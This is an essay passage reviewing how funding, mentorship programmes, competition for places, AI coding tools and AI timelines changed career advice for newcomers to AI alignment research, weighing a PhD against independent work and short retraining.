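Money, new programmes, competition, AI tools and timelines all changed over the same few years, so nobody can measure how much each one affected the advice. They didn't all change it in the same direction, and some of their effects are easier to see than others.

When funding was easier to get, more people could work independently, but advisers still weren't persuaded that most beginners were suited to it. In the same year that Rogers-Smith was sending readers to funders, Hobbhahn warned that solo projects often disappoint. Funding later tightened, removing an option that most advisers had recommended only for limited purposes, such as replicating papers. This made a PhD more attractive, at least as a source of income. One commenter on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* called a PhD the easiest research funding available to someone without one.

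The new programmes changed more, because they offered beginners a mentor without a commitment of several years. They weaken Gleave's comparison between a PhD and working alone, though not his point that a few months of mentoring can't replace several years of it. Competition for places then meant that beginners couldn't count on getting in. This competition explains why Beard emphasises public projects so much, and why somebody with seven months of rejections might stop applying.

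AI tools probably explain some of the confidence in short retraining. Nanda was struck by how much better one group of his MATS scholars did than the group about six months earlier, and attributed a good part of the difference to better language models for coding. These tools make the three-month route quicker but not safer, because they may eventually reduce the number of junior jobs open to people who retrain quickly.

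AI timelines had the clearest effect on advice about PhDs, where several advisers cited them as a reason. Ngo mentioned them in 2023 when he told students to find a supervisor who would support alignment work, and Gleave accepted that a PhD looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years. Short timelines didn't settle whether to work alone, however. Because of them, Todd recommended finding a role quickly, while *Stop Applying And Get To Work* recommended giving up the job search.
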